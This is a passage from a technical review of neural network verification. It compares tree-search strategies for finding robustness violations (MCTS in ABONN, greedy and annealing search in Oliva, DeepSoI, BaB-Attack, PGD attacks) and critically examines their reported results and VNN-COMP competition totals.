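MCTS therefore has to do better than c = 0 to justify the node counts. Fukuda and colleagues tested different values of λ and c in three sets of runs. The best value of c was 0.2 in two sets, but in the third, c = 0 did slightly better than c = 0.2. They conclude that potentiality is a good guide even without exploration, and that some exploration improves average performance. The tests support the second conclusion less strongly, because c = 0.2 did worse than c = 0 in one of the three sets.

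λ = 0.5 worked best in all three sets, which Fukuda and colleagues take as evidence that depth and bound both help to predict violations. But changing λ also changes how much the search explores. Without the depth term, the selection score at λ = 0.5 and c = 0.2 is half the score at λ = 0 and c = 0.4, so both settings would open subproblems in the same order. At λ = 1 the bound drops out of the score, and on a large network the depth term is so small that the exploration bonus at c = 0.2 determines nearly every choice.

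The advantage of λ = 0.5 could therefore come from a better balance between bounds and node counts and have almost nothing to do with depth. At c = 0 there is no bonus to balance, so any difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 would have to come from the depth term.

### Results on 552 instances

Fukuda and colleagues compared ABONN with breadth-first search and α,β-CROWN on local robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. The table shows how many instances each solved, counting both proofs and violations.

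| Network | ReLUs | Instances | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| Total | | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |

Breadth-first search is the more informative comparison because it uses the same relaxation and splitting rule, DeepSplit, as Monte Carlo tree search. α,β-CROWN differs in both and ran without a GPU, so its lower total is weak evidence about the effect of search order.

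All of ABONN's gain comes from the CIFAR-10 networks, where it solved 248 of 336 instances and breadth-first search solved 76. On MNIST it solved 149, five fewer than breadth-first search. It was also slower on the MNIST network with four hidden layers, averaging 270 seconds compared with 201 for breadth-first search. On the network with two hidden layers, both took about 250 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 20.

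Fukuda and colleagues describe the MNIST results as comparable and don't examine the losses. Some of the lost instances may have violations in subproblems whose bounds looked unpromising but that breadth-first search happened to reach sooner. For others, the proof may have finished just inside the time limit with one method and just outside it with the other.

The large gain on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that ABONN beats a first-in-first-out queue on those networks, but it doesn't show how much MCTS contributes. The tests of c suggest that ABONN would have kept much of its advantage without exploration. The main comparison doesn't include a full run of lowest-bound-first search on the 552 instances, which would have shown how much the node counts add.

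### How large are the speedups?

Fukuda and colleagues' abstract reports speedups over the baselines of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, but their discussion of the results reports about 1 to 5 times on MNIST and 20 to 80 times on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figures could both be right if 15.2 is an outlier. The CIFAR-10 figures conflict, because a speedup of 80 times would exceed the abstract's maximum of 24.7.

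Breadth-first search's average time is 4.4 times ABONN's on CIFAR-10 Base, 2.9 times on Wide and 2.0 times on Deep. These ratios compare average times, which neither range does. The average of the individual speedups could be higher, since a few very fast runs would raise it a lot.

The averages are hard to interpret because it isn't clear which instances they cover. On CIFAR-10 Deep, breadth-first search failed to solve 97 of 120 instances. If each failure counted as 1,000 seconds, the average over all 120 would be at least 808 seconds, but the reported average is 750.

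The time limit also distorts individual speedups. If ABONN solves an instance in 20 seconds and breadth-first search times out, the recorded speedup is 50, no matter how much longer breadth-first search would have needed. The number of solved instances is a more reliable measure of ABONN's advantage than these ratios.

### The unexpected gain on certified instances

For two of the networks, Fukuda and colleagues also compare running times separately for violated and certified instances. On the MNIST network with two hidden layers, times on violated instances varied less with ABONN than with breadth-first search, while times on certified instances were almost the same. One would expect this from a change in search order.

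On CIFAR-10 Deep, ABONN was much faster on violated instances and also faster on certified ones. Fukuda and colleagues call this surprising. They infer that ABONN visited fewer subproblems, and suggest that its search order led DeepSplit to choose better neurons.

That explanation doesn't fit the algorithm described in the paper. The splitting rule takes only the current subproblem as input, so a proof requires the same tree regardless of the order in which subproblems are opened.

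The explanation could still be right if the program differs from its description. For example, if DeepSplit's scores used values left over from the previously processed subproblem, the order would affect the choice of neurons. The time per bound could also differ even if the trees were identical. A linear programming solver can often start from the solution to a similar problem, so each bound would tend to take less time in a search that stays in one branch for longer. Fukuda and colleagues report times for these instances but not the number of subproblems, which would distinguish between these explanations.

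The uncertainty also affects the main result, because the solved totals combine proofs and violations. ABONN solved 172 more CIFAR-10 instances than breadth-first search. If search order affected only violated instances, nearly all of those 172 would have to be violations, so about half or more of the 336 CIFAR-10 instances would be falsifiable. If many of the 172 were proofs, something other than search order must have contributed.

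Later results make it less likely that exploring suspicious subproblems first helps DeepSplit choose better neurons. Zhang and colleagues' verifier Oliva uses the same potentiality score and also splits with DeepSplit, so such an effect should have produced gains on certified instances as well. Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva was generally on par with breadth-first search on those instances, and that its advantage came from the violated ones.

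## Do greedy and randomised searches find violations faster than Monte Carlo tree search?

Zhang and colleagues' verifier Oliva replaces ABONN's Monte Carlo tree search with either of two simpler strategies. One always opens the subproblem with the highest counterexample potentiality, and the other sometimes picks a branch at random. On 690 instances, the greedy version solved 539 and the randomised version 510, while breadth-first search solved 276. But there is little sign that either is better than Monte Carlo tree search. On the CIFAR-10 networks, greedy Oliva and ABONN each solved 74% of the instances in separate experiments.

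### The greedy version

Oliva uses ABONN's score, which weights a subproblem's depth by λ and its lower bound by 1 − λ, and explores the tree in the same rounds. Its greedy version leaves out the bonus for little-explored branches and always moves to the child with the higher reward. The greedy version is therefore the same search as Fukuda and colleagues' ABONN with c = 0.

At λ = 0, the score is p̂/p̂min. Both numbers are negative, so the subproblem with the lowest bound scores highest, and greedy Oliva becomes lowest-bound-first search, which Bunel and colleagues had implemented five years earlier. At λ = 1, the score no longer depends on the bound, and Oliva becomes depth-first search, always picking the deepest open subproblem. The default is λ = 0.5, as in ABONN, and on large networks the resulting search order is close to lowest-bound-first.

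The greedy version of Oliva keeps every open subproblem and returns to one as soon as its score is the highest in the tree. Zhang and colleagues compare it to hill climbing, which always moves to the best nearby option and can get stuck at a local optimum. The comparison is a little unfair because hill climbing discards the options it passes over. Oliva can't get stuck this way, but it can spend most of its time limit in a region where the bounds are misleadingly low.

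### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is named after the slow cooling that lets a metal settle into a stable state. The search has a temperature T that starts high and gradually falls. It often accepts a worse option when T is high and rarely does when T is low.

Oliva starts with T = 1 and multiplies T by 0.99 at the beginning of each round. At every split on the way down from the root, it compares the rewards of the two children and computes

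Δ = exp((R_low − R_high) / T).

With probability Δ, the search picks either child with equal chance, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher reward. It therefore enters the lower-reward child with probability Δ/2, which is at most one half.

Suppose the two children have rewards of 0.40 and 0.30. In round 200, T = 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134, so Δ = exp(−0.1/0.134) = 0.47, and Oliva enters the lower-scoring child 24% of the time. The table shows how this chance changes if the rewards stay the same.

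| Round | Temperature | Chance of the lower-scoring child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A proved child has a reward of −∞, which makes Δ zero, so Oliva never returns to a part of the tree it has finished. The randomised version can therefore still prove specifications.

In its early rounds, simulated annealing chooses branches almost at random, so it behaves much like breadth-first search. A purely random search that hasn't yet proved any subproblems needs 255 splits on average to create a given subproblem at depth 8, while breadth-first search needs between 128 and 255. By its final rounds, annealing is close to the greedy version. ABONN also mixes breadth-first and greedy search, but its parameter c stays fixed throughout the run. A tutorial at the software engineering conference ASE (2025) presents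 MCTS and simulated annealing as alternative searches guided by the same score.

### When do repeated random dives help?

Randomness is useful when the score is wrong. Suppose a tree has ten levels of splits and one violating leaf, and a search dives from the root to a leaf, entering the correct half with 90% probability at each level. A dive then reaches the violation with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the dives are independent, the search needs about three on average, and five dives find the violation 88% of the time. A deterministic dive follows the same path every time, so repeating it gains nothing.

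Real dives are less independent than this. A score that prefers the wrong half of some split will prefer it in every dive, and only a random choice against the score can correct the mistake. Suppose the search follows the score 90% of the time and goes against it 10% of the time:

| Splits on the path where the score is wrong | Chance per random dive | Random dives needed, on average | Deterministic dives needed |
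|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 26 | never succeeds |
| 2 | 0.43% | 232 | never succeeds |

Randomness therefore wastes time when the score is right and helps when it is wrong once. When the score is wrong twice, the randomised search computes more bounds than searching the whole tree would. Each dive computes 20 bounds below the root, so 232 dives compute about 4,600, while the whole tree has 2,047 subproblems.

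A search that keeps a record of its earlier dives can recover from a wrong choice without randomness. If the score is wrong at one of the ten splits, the search can try the other branch at each split in turn, which takes at most ten more dives. Both versions of Oliva keep such a record by storing the tree and updating its rewards after every round. The case for random dives therefore applies mainly to separate runs, because a new random seed makes the annealing version explore the tree in a different order, whereas greedy Oliva repeats the same search.

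### Results on 690 instances

Zhang and colleagues tested local robustness on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. Oliva and the breadth-first baseline use the same relaxation and splitting rule (DeepSplit). The table gives the number of solved instances, and the results for the annealing version come from a single run.

| Network | Instances | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
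|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

As with ABONN, the gain comes from the CIFAR-10 networks, where greedy Oliva solved 377 of 512 instances and breadth-first search solved 115. On MNIST, greedy Oliva solved 162 instances, breadth-first search solved 161, and the annealing version solved 152.

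Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that the greedy version of Oliva solved 99 instances on the smaller MNIST network. In their table, however, annealing solved 99 and the greedy version solved 95, one fewer than breadth-first search. Their pairwise counts support the table. Greedy Oliva solved 271 instances that breadth-first search missed, and breadth-first search solved 8 that greedy Oliva missed, which matches the difference of 263 between their totals.

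The greedy version also solved 40 instances that annealing missed, and annealing solved 11 that the greedy version missed. Running both would have solved 550 instances, so adding a single annealing run to a greedy one helps little.

The median speedup over breadth-first search was 2.21 for the greedy version and 2.18 for annealing. The means were higher, 7.27 and 7.57, because a few instances had very large speedups. The medians were between 1.04 and 1.17 on the MNIST networks and about 7 on CIFAR-10 Base.

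The greedy version's speedups ranged from 0.02 to 81. Many of the largest came from instances where breadth-first search took about 1,000 seconds, so the time limit may have capped some of these speedups. A speedup of 0.02 means greedy Oliva took 50 times as long as breadth-first search. Given the time limit, breadth-first search must have solved that instance within about 20 seconds.

Proving that a property holds requires searching the same tree in any order, so the slowdown probably happened on an instance with a violation, which breadth-first search reached early while the score-guided search explored other subproblems first.

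Separate results for violated and certified instances fit this account. On violated instances, the greedy version's median speedup was about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 Base and about 3 on CIFAR-10 Deep, where the maximum was about 5. On certified instances, both versions of Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search.

### Greedy search and annealing against MCTS

The closest comparison between greedy search and MCTS is Fukuda and colleagues' test, in which c = 0 beat the default in one of three sets of runs. The two papers' main results can also be roughly compared, because both teams used the same type of machine and time limit. On CIFAR-10, breadth-first search solved 22–23% of the instances in each experiment, so the two sets of instances seem about equally hard for that baseline. ABONN and greedy Oliva each solved 74%, and the annealing version of Oliva solved 70%.

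The results agree less closely for individual networks. ABONN solved a larger share of the instances on Base (92% against 89%) and Wide (74% against 67%), while greedy Oliva solved more on Deep (64% against 56%). The papers give different numbers of ReLUs for Base, 4,852 and 3,172, so the networks may not be identical. Still, a large advantage for either search would probably have appeared in the totals.

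Zhang and colleagues compared annealing with ABONN on 34 violated instances. Annealing was often faster on those that took more than 300 seconds, and in many cases repeated annealing runs found a violation that ABONN missed. On one instance, ABONN failed even when they let it run past the time limit, while annealing eventually succeeded.

These results support the argument that a search that fails with one random seed can succeed with another, but they don't show that annealing is faster when both methods get the same amount of computation. If annealing has a 30% chance of success in each 1,000-second run, at least one of five runs will find the violation 83% of the time, but the five runs can take up to 5,000 seconds. A fair comparison would give ABONN the same total time, perhaps divided among runs with different values of c.

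In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran annealing five times on every instance. Most runs took between half and twice as long as the greedy version. The times would likely vary more if luck had a large effect on most instances, so repeated runs are probably worth the extra time only on a minority of hard ones.

### How much of the gain comes from leaving breadth-first order?

Zhang and colleagues varied λ on 25 instances of CIFAR-10 Wide, including 12 that breadth-first search had left unsolved. Every value they tested from 0 to 1 beat breadth-first search on average, with mean speedups between 3.39 and 4.69, and the best value was 0.5.

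The paper concludes that depth and bound are both effective guides. But at λ = 1, where the search ignores the size of the bounds and goes deep, it was at least 3.39 times as fast as breadth-first search. The best setting was therefore at most 1.4 times as good as depth-first search on this measure. Most of the gain in this test came from not using breadth-first order, which many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, had already abandoned.

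The mean speedup also exaggerates the difference between two searches. In the depth-10 tree from the earlier sections, breadth-first search needs 1.5 times as many visits on average as depth-first search. But the average of the speedups on individual instances is about 4, because depth-first search sometimes finds the violation within a few dozen visits. Even two depth-first searches that choose at random which half to enter first each have a mean speedup of about 2.8 over the other, although neither is better.

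A mean speedup between 3.39 and 4.69 is thus about what depth-first search would achieve without any information about where the violation is. The median is a safer measure, and for this uninformed search it is 1.5 in this tree. Oliva's median speedups of 2.5 to 3 on violated instances are higher, so the bounds may well have helped, but by much less than the speedups of up to 81 suggest.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of annealing's cooling rate raise a further doubt. On CIFAR-10 Wide, annealing's median speedup over the greedy version was above 1 at every rate they tried, but its mean speedup was 0.94 at the default rate of 0.99. Annealing was faster on average with the slowest cooling they tested, which multiplied T by 0.999 in each round. At that rate, T is still 0.61 after 500 rounds. If two children then have rewards of 0.40 and 0.30, the search enters the lower-scoring one 42% of the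 time.

A search that consists mostly of coin tosses should be about as slow as breadth-first search, but this one kept up with a greedy search that was several times as fast as breadth-first, and it is hard to see why. Most runs were probably too short for a falling temperature to explain the result. The temperature takes thousands of rounds to fall, but more than half of the baseline's trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems, and Oliva creates 1,000 subproblems in about 500 rounds.

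The other possibility is that Oliva's program has an advantage over the baseline's that is unrelated to search order, such as taking less time per bound. The speedups on CIFAR-10 Base also suggest this. The lowest was 1.07, so greedy Oliva was always at least 7% faster, whereas changing only the search order should make some proofs slightly slower.

### The hardware and the choice of instances

Both ABONN and Oliva ran on an eight-core CPU without a GPU. This is fair to the breadth-first baseline, which uses the same bounding method, but not to α,β-CROWN, which normally runs on a GPU. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, left α,β-CROWN out of their CPU experiments mainly for this reason. Greedy Oliva's lead of 232 instances over α,β-CROWN is therefore weak evidence of which search order is better.

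On a GPU, Oliva could fill large batches more easily than ABONN. The greedy version could take the highest-scoring subproblems for each batch, and the annealing version could run many random descents from the root, most of which would end at different subproblems.

Zhang and colleagues used the breadth-first baseline to choose the perturbation size ε for each image. They began with the range from 0 to 16/255 and ran the baseline at the midpoint, 8/255. If it needed at least one split, they accepted that ε. If the first bound proved the specification, they tried a larger ε, and if it led to a real counterexample, they tried a smaller one.

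Oliva and the baseline would both have settled the excluded instances with the same first bound, so this procedure doesn't favour Oliva in principle. But it removes many ties, so the reported speedups apply only to instances that need branching. The procedure also doesn't exclude instances that a fast adversarial attack could falsify. It produced 690 instances from at most 268 different images, so many instances test the same image with a different ε, and the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

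The mix of violated and certified instances matters even more. As with ABONN, if search order helps only on violated instances, at least about half of the CIFAR-10 instances must be violated. This is possible because the search for ε starts at a fairly large value.

When Ren and colleagues later tested the same five networks, α,β-CROWN solved more instances in total than Oliva, reversing the earlier ranking, and Oliva led only in the number of violations found. On CIFAR-10, Oliva found violations in 27 of 300 instances and certified 173, while α,β-CROWN found one violation and certified 224.

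The two experiments are compatible if Zhang and colleagues' instances include far more violations than Ren and colleagues' instances. Oliva would then do better on the first set because it finds violations, and α,β-CROWN would do better on the second because it is better at proofs. Which tool solves more instances in total can therefore depend on how many of the specifications are false.

### DeepSoI: random search inside a subproblem

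Zhang and colleagues describe Oliva as the first verifier to use stochastic optimisation "by taking the sub-problems as the search space". Wu and colleagues had published a stochastic search for counterexamples three years earlier, but their method, DeepSoI, searches over the signs of the ReLUs' inputs inside a single subproblem and does not change how the verifier chooses the next subproblem.

DeepSoI starts from the fact that a relaxation can give a ReLU the wrong output. If a ReLU has input z and the relaxation assigns it the output y, its error is

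min(y − z, y).

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. The minimum is zero exactly when y = max(0, z). Adding up the minimums for all ReLUs gives the sum of infeasibilities, or SoI. If a solution to the relaxation violates the specification and has an SoI of zero, every ReLU behaves as it does in the real network, so the solution is a real counterexample.

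In the two-neuron example from the first section, A's output is correct at the relaxation's minimum and B's is 0.25 too high, so the SoI is 0.25. This measures how far the spurious counterexample is from being real.

The SoI is difficult to minimise because each ReLU's error is the smaller of two terms. Once one term has been fixed for every ReLU, however, the sum is linear, and linear programming can find its minimum. With N unstable ReLUs there are 2^N ways to fix the terms, so DeepSoI samples them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

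1. Fix the terms according to the signs in the relaxation's solution, and minimise the resulting sum.
2. Pick a ReLU at random, switch its term and minimise the new sum.
3. If the minimum falls, keep the switch. If it rises from m to m′, keep the switch with probability exp(−10(m′ − m)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the minimum is zero, which gives a real counterexample, or until the search has rejected two switches.

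In step 3, DeepSoI accepts a rise of 0.1 with probability 37% and one of 0.5 with probability 0.7%. The formula resembles Oliva's, but the factor of 10 stays constant, so there is no cooling. If DeepSoI finds no counterexample, the verifier splits the subproblem as usual, so the whole method can still produce proofs.

Wu and colleagues added DeepSoI to Marabou and tested it on 990 instances, with one CPU thread and a one-hour limit. Marabou solved 463 instances without DeepSoI and 711 with it, using the same splitting rule and initial bounds. It solved 730 when DeepSoI was combined with the pseudo-impact splitting rule, which chooses neurons based on changes in the SoI. This is clearer evidence than Oliva's comparison with α,β-CROWN, because each version differs from the previous one in a single component.

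Wu and colleagues also tried a greedier search, which moves to a better set of terms whenever a single switch leads to one, and otherwise makes a random switch. It solved 721 instances, nine fewer than Metropolis–Hastings, and took less time on those it solved. As with the two versions of Oliva, changing the balance between greed and randomness made much less difference than replacing the baseline with either search.

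Most of DeepSoI's advantage was on violated instances. With two threads each, a combination of two DeepSoI versions solved 742 instances and the verifier ERAN solved 673. Both tools handled most of the certified instances quickly, but the DeepSoI combination found many more violations. It also found violations that are hard for attacks to find. On 120 MNIST instances, Wu and colleagues started from the smallest perturbation that the attack program AutoAttack had found and searched for smaller ones. They succeeded on 53% of the instances, with an average reduction of 26%.

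The number of rejections that DeepSoI allows determines how long it stays in a subproblem. In a test on 360 instances, raising the limit from one rejection to six increased the number of falsified instances from 192 to 207 and reduced the number of certified ones from 91 to 89. On instances certified at every setting, the average time was 98 seconds with a limit of one, 84 seconds with three and 188 seconds with six. Wu and colleagues attribute the shorter time at three to bounds that the linear programming solver discovers during the random search and can reuse later.

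DeepSoI searches inside subproblems and Oliva chooses between them, so a verifier could use both. It could also rank its open subproblems by the lowest SoI that DeepSoI found in each. A low SoI means that the relaxation's solution nearly matches the real network, whereas p̂ can be very negative just because the relaxation is loose.

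## What is left for tree search after adversarial attacks have run?

Most verifiers try a fast attack before they start to branch, so a better search order can only add violations that the attack misses. On most benchmarks, the attack seems to miss few. According to the tables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool with no tree search falsified 1,007 instances, while α,β-CROWN falsified 1,087 on the same benchmarks.

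### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the safety margin f downhill:

1. Pick a random input x in the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient of f at x, which gives the effect of a small change in each input dimension.
3. Move every dimension a small step in the direction that lowers f.
4. If a dimension has left its allowed range, set it to the nearest end of the range. This is the projection.
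5. If f(x) ≤ 0, stop: x is a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a fixed number of steps start again from step 1.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how an attack can succeed or fail. With the constant 0.4, the network is f(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) on [−1, 1], and every x from −0.1 upwards violates the specification. An attack that starts at −0.45 with a step of 0.1 moves right and reaches a violation at −0.05 after four steps. An attack that starts at −0.8 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. A quarter of all starting points have this problem, so the probability that five random starts all fail is only 0.1%.

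Larger networks also have local minima with positive values, and an attack that reaches one stays there. More restarts help only if enough starting points lead to a violation. With 500 restarts, the probability of finding a violation is 99% if one starting point in a hundred leads to one, but 39% if one in a thousand does.

### Why the attack comes first

Trying an attack first takes a few seconds and ends the run if it succeeds. Suppose the attack takes *a* seconds and succeeds on a fraction *p* of the instances, on which tree search would take *t* seconds. Running the attack first saves time on average if *a* < *p* · *t*. For example, a two-second attack that can replace 200 seconds of tree search is worthwhile if it succeeds on more than 1% of instances. In the 2026 competition, a basic PGD attack settled 30% of the instances in the main track, and a bounding pass without any splits settled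 another 16%.

α,β-CROWN typically runs these two steps before it branches. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, go further and write that refuting a property typically means finding the counterexample with an attack. Their own verifier uses branch and bound for proofs and repeats a gradient attack with various settings to look for violations. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, runs an attack and branch and bound in parallel, which avoids delaying the proofs but divides the hardware between them.

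The attack changes how much a better search order is worth. If the attack finds a share a of the violations and tree search finds a share s of the rest within the time limit, the verifier falsifies

a + (1 − a)s

of the violated instances. With a = 90%, doubling s from 20% to 40% raises the total from 92% to 94%. An experiment that leaves out the attack could report the same improvement as a doubling.

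The remaining violations are also probably atypical, because attacks tend to miss violations that few starting points lead to. These may occupy only a small part of the tree. A good search order helps most when violating leaves are rare, so it could save a lot of time on such an instance. But the instance may also be too hard to solve within the time limit, whatever the order.

### Searching linear regions

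A verifier can look for these violations by searching over the signs of the ReLUs' inputs instead of over the network's inputs. All network inputs that produce the same sign pattern form a linear region. The network is an affine function within that region, so an exact solver can find the best point there without following a gradient.

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses this to look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Within one region, finding that change is a quadratic program if its size is measured by Euclidean length, and a linear program if it is measured by the largest change to any pixel. The method starts from the result of a fast attack, picks random points near the best adversarial images found so far, and solves the problem in each point's region. It alternates between exploring around several good images and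 searching close to the best one.

With Croce and Hein's settings, the method checks at most 1,531 regions per image. They compared it with exact optima on 50 MNIST images and two small networks, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. It found the smallest possible change for all 50 images on both networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack, then the state of the art, found changes that were on average 3% and 7% larger than necessary, and up to 45% larger. On larger networks, where there was no exact optimum to compare with, the method beat Carlini and Wagner's attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

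Random points are more likely to fall in large regions than in small ones. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage, because a limited number of regions then covers more of the input space, but it is a drawback if the only violation is in a tiny region. The method also computes no lower bounds, so it can't rule out whole groups of regions as branch and bound does.

### BaB-Attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined the search over sign patterns with a verifier's bounds in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (a different paper from the one that introduced Oliva). Their method, BaB-Attack, uses the same tree as a verifier that splits ReLUs, but only to look for violations, not to finish a proof.

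Its main search is a beam search, which keeps a fixed number K of subproblems at each stage and drops the others:

1. Split the root on D neurons at once, which gives 2ᴰ subproblems.
2. Compute all their lower bounds in one batch on a GPU and discard the subproblems with positive bounds.
3. Draw K of the others at random, giving lower bounds a higher probability.
4. Split each of the K subproblems on D more neurons and go back to step 2.

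With D = 3 and K = 4, the first round computes 8 bounds and each later round computes 32. The search reaches depth 30 after 296 bounds, while a complete tree of that depth has more than two billion subproblems. Beam search thus avoids returning to shallow subproblems, which slows lowest-bound-first search. But it may drop the branch that contains the violation, and without backtracking it never returns to that branch.

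In step 3, the probability of drawing a subproblem is proportional to exp(−T · p̂), with T = 0.1. By this formula, a subproblem with a bound of −3 is only 1.22 times as likely to be drawn as one with a bound of −1, so the choice is nearly uniform unless the bounds differ a lot. If the program divides by T instead, as is usual for a temperature, the ratio is about 485 million, and the subproblems with the lowest bounds are nearly always drawn.

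BaB-Attack passes the most promising subproblems to an integer-programming solver before the beam search has fixed every ReLU, and the solver searches over the remaining signs. To make this easier, BaB-Attack keeps a pool of near misses, which are inputs with a small positive margin found by attacks that need little compute.

When diving, BaB-Attack fixes a neuron's sign in the solver's problem, without trying the other sign, if enough of the near misses have the same sign there (for example, at least 90%). It also runs a local search that starts at the bottom of the tree. This search takes one of the best near misses, keeps most of its signs and frees only the neurons whose signs differ among the near misses. If 40 neurons are free, the solver has at most 2⁴⁰ sign patterns to search, however many neurons the network has.

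### How many violations did the attacks miss?

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on instances that had survived unusually strong attacks. For each of eight networks, they took 10,000 test images and ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. From the images that survived, they removed those that α,β-CROWN could prove robust and called the rest hard instances. Two of the networks, which had been through certified training, had only one hard instance between them, and the table covers the other six.

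| Network | Falsified by attacks | Hard instances | Hard instances falsified by integer programming | By BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |
| Total | 13,430 | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

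The attacks had already found 13,430 violations, and BaB-Attack added 88. BaB-Attack was much faster than the integer-programming solver on its own. On MNIST B, it averaged 167 seconds on the instances it falsified, compared with 2,210 for the solver. Six other attacks also did poorly on the hard instances. The best, a random search called Square, falsified seven.

The attacks therefore found 99.3% of all known violations on these networks. Their true share could be lower, because BaB-Attack may also have missed violations in the other 3,112 hard instances. If every hard instance had a violation, the attacks would have found 81%. A good search method could therefore find many more than 88 violations, but nobody knows how many.

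Tree search also does not account for all of the 88. On MNIST B, beam search falsified 6 instances when guided by the bounds and 4 when it chose subproblems at random. Adding diving to the guided search raised the total to 10, adding local search instead raised it to 31, and the full method falsified 32. Most of the gain on this network therefore came from the local search, which starts from an attack's near misses. The tree contributed more on MNIST A, where guided beam search falsified 16 instances on its own, twice as many as random beam search, and the local search added the last four.

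α,β-CROWN also mixes attack with tree search. While bounding subproblems, it can run PGD from the inputs that the bounding step produces, and BaB-Attack adds the resulting near misses to its pool. Zhang and colleagues say in their conference slides that BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN. They recommend it only for instances on which simpler attacks have failed, because it can take several minutes per instance.

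### The rules of the competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, gives broader evidence because it includes many kinds of networks. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer processors. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used a machine with a GPU.

Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed, so a tool scores the same whether it finds a violation in one second or one hundred, if it meets the time limit. The organisers also rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, whether the benchmark has 12 instances or 1,080.

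Tools must supply evidence for a claimed violation but not for a proof, so the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation or the benchmark has a known answer. In 2026, the tool ACT certified all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, while no other tool certified more than 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full points. The proofs may well be correct, but a better search for violations would make such totals easier to trust.

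Rounding can also make a counterexample very close to the decision boundary violate the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice, with and without a small tolerance. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly in the allowed region. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. This matters for tree search if the violations that attacks miss tend to have very small margins.

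### Falsified and certified totals

The table shows results for the main track. The benchmarks changed between the years, so it is better to compare tools within a year.

| Tool | Falsified, 2025 | Certified, 2025 | Falsified, 2026 | Certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
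| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 998 | 1,639 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 898 | 878 |
| n2v | – | – | 1,045 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 1,007 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN won both years. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came a close second in 2026. The tools differ much more in their proofs than in the violations they find. In 2025, PyRAT falsified 94% as many instances as α,β-CROWN but certified only 72% as many. In 2026, n2v falsified 88% as many and certified 32% as many. Improvements to branching show the same pattern: Davis and colleagues' lookahead rule added only proofs to α,β-CROWN's total.

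NeuralSAT's total for 2026 probably understates how many violations it found. On SafeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, it falsified 573 instances and received 86 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The sum, 659, is close to the 662 violations that the best tools found. Most of the penalties were therefore probably for violations that NeuralSAT detected but failed to document correctly.

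Neither year's totals separate violations found by attacks from those found by tree search. For ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the running times suggest that α,β-CROWN found all 45 violations before it began to branch. It took between about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds on each of those instances. Its proofs took either less than 0.3 seconds or at least 1.4 seconds, and the slower ones presumably needed branching.

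### A verifier without tree search

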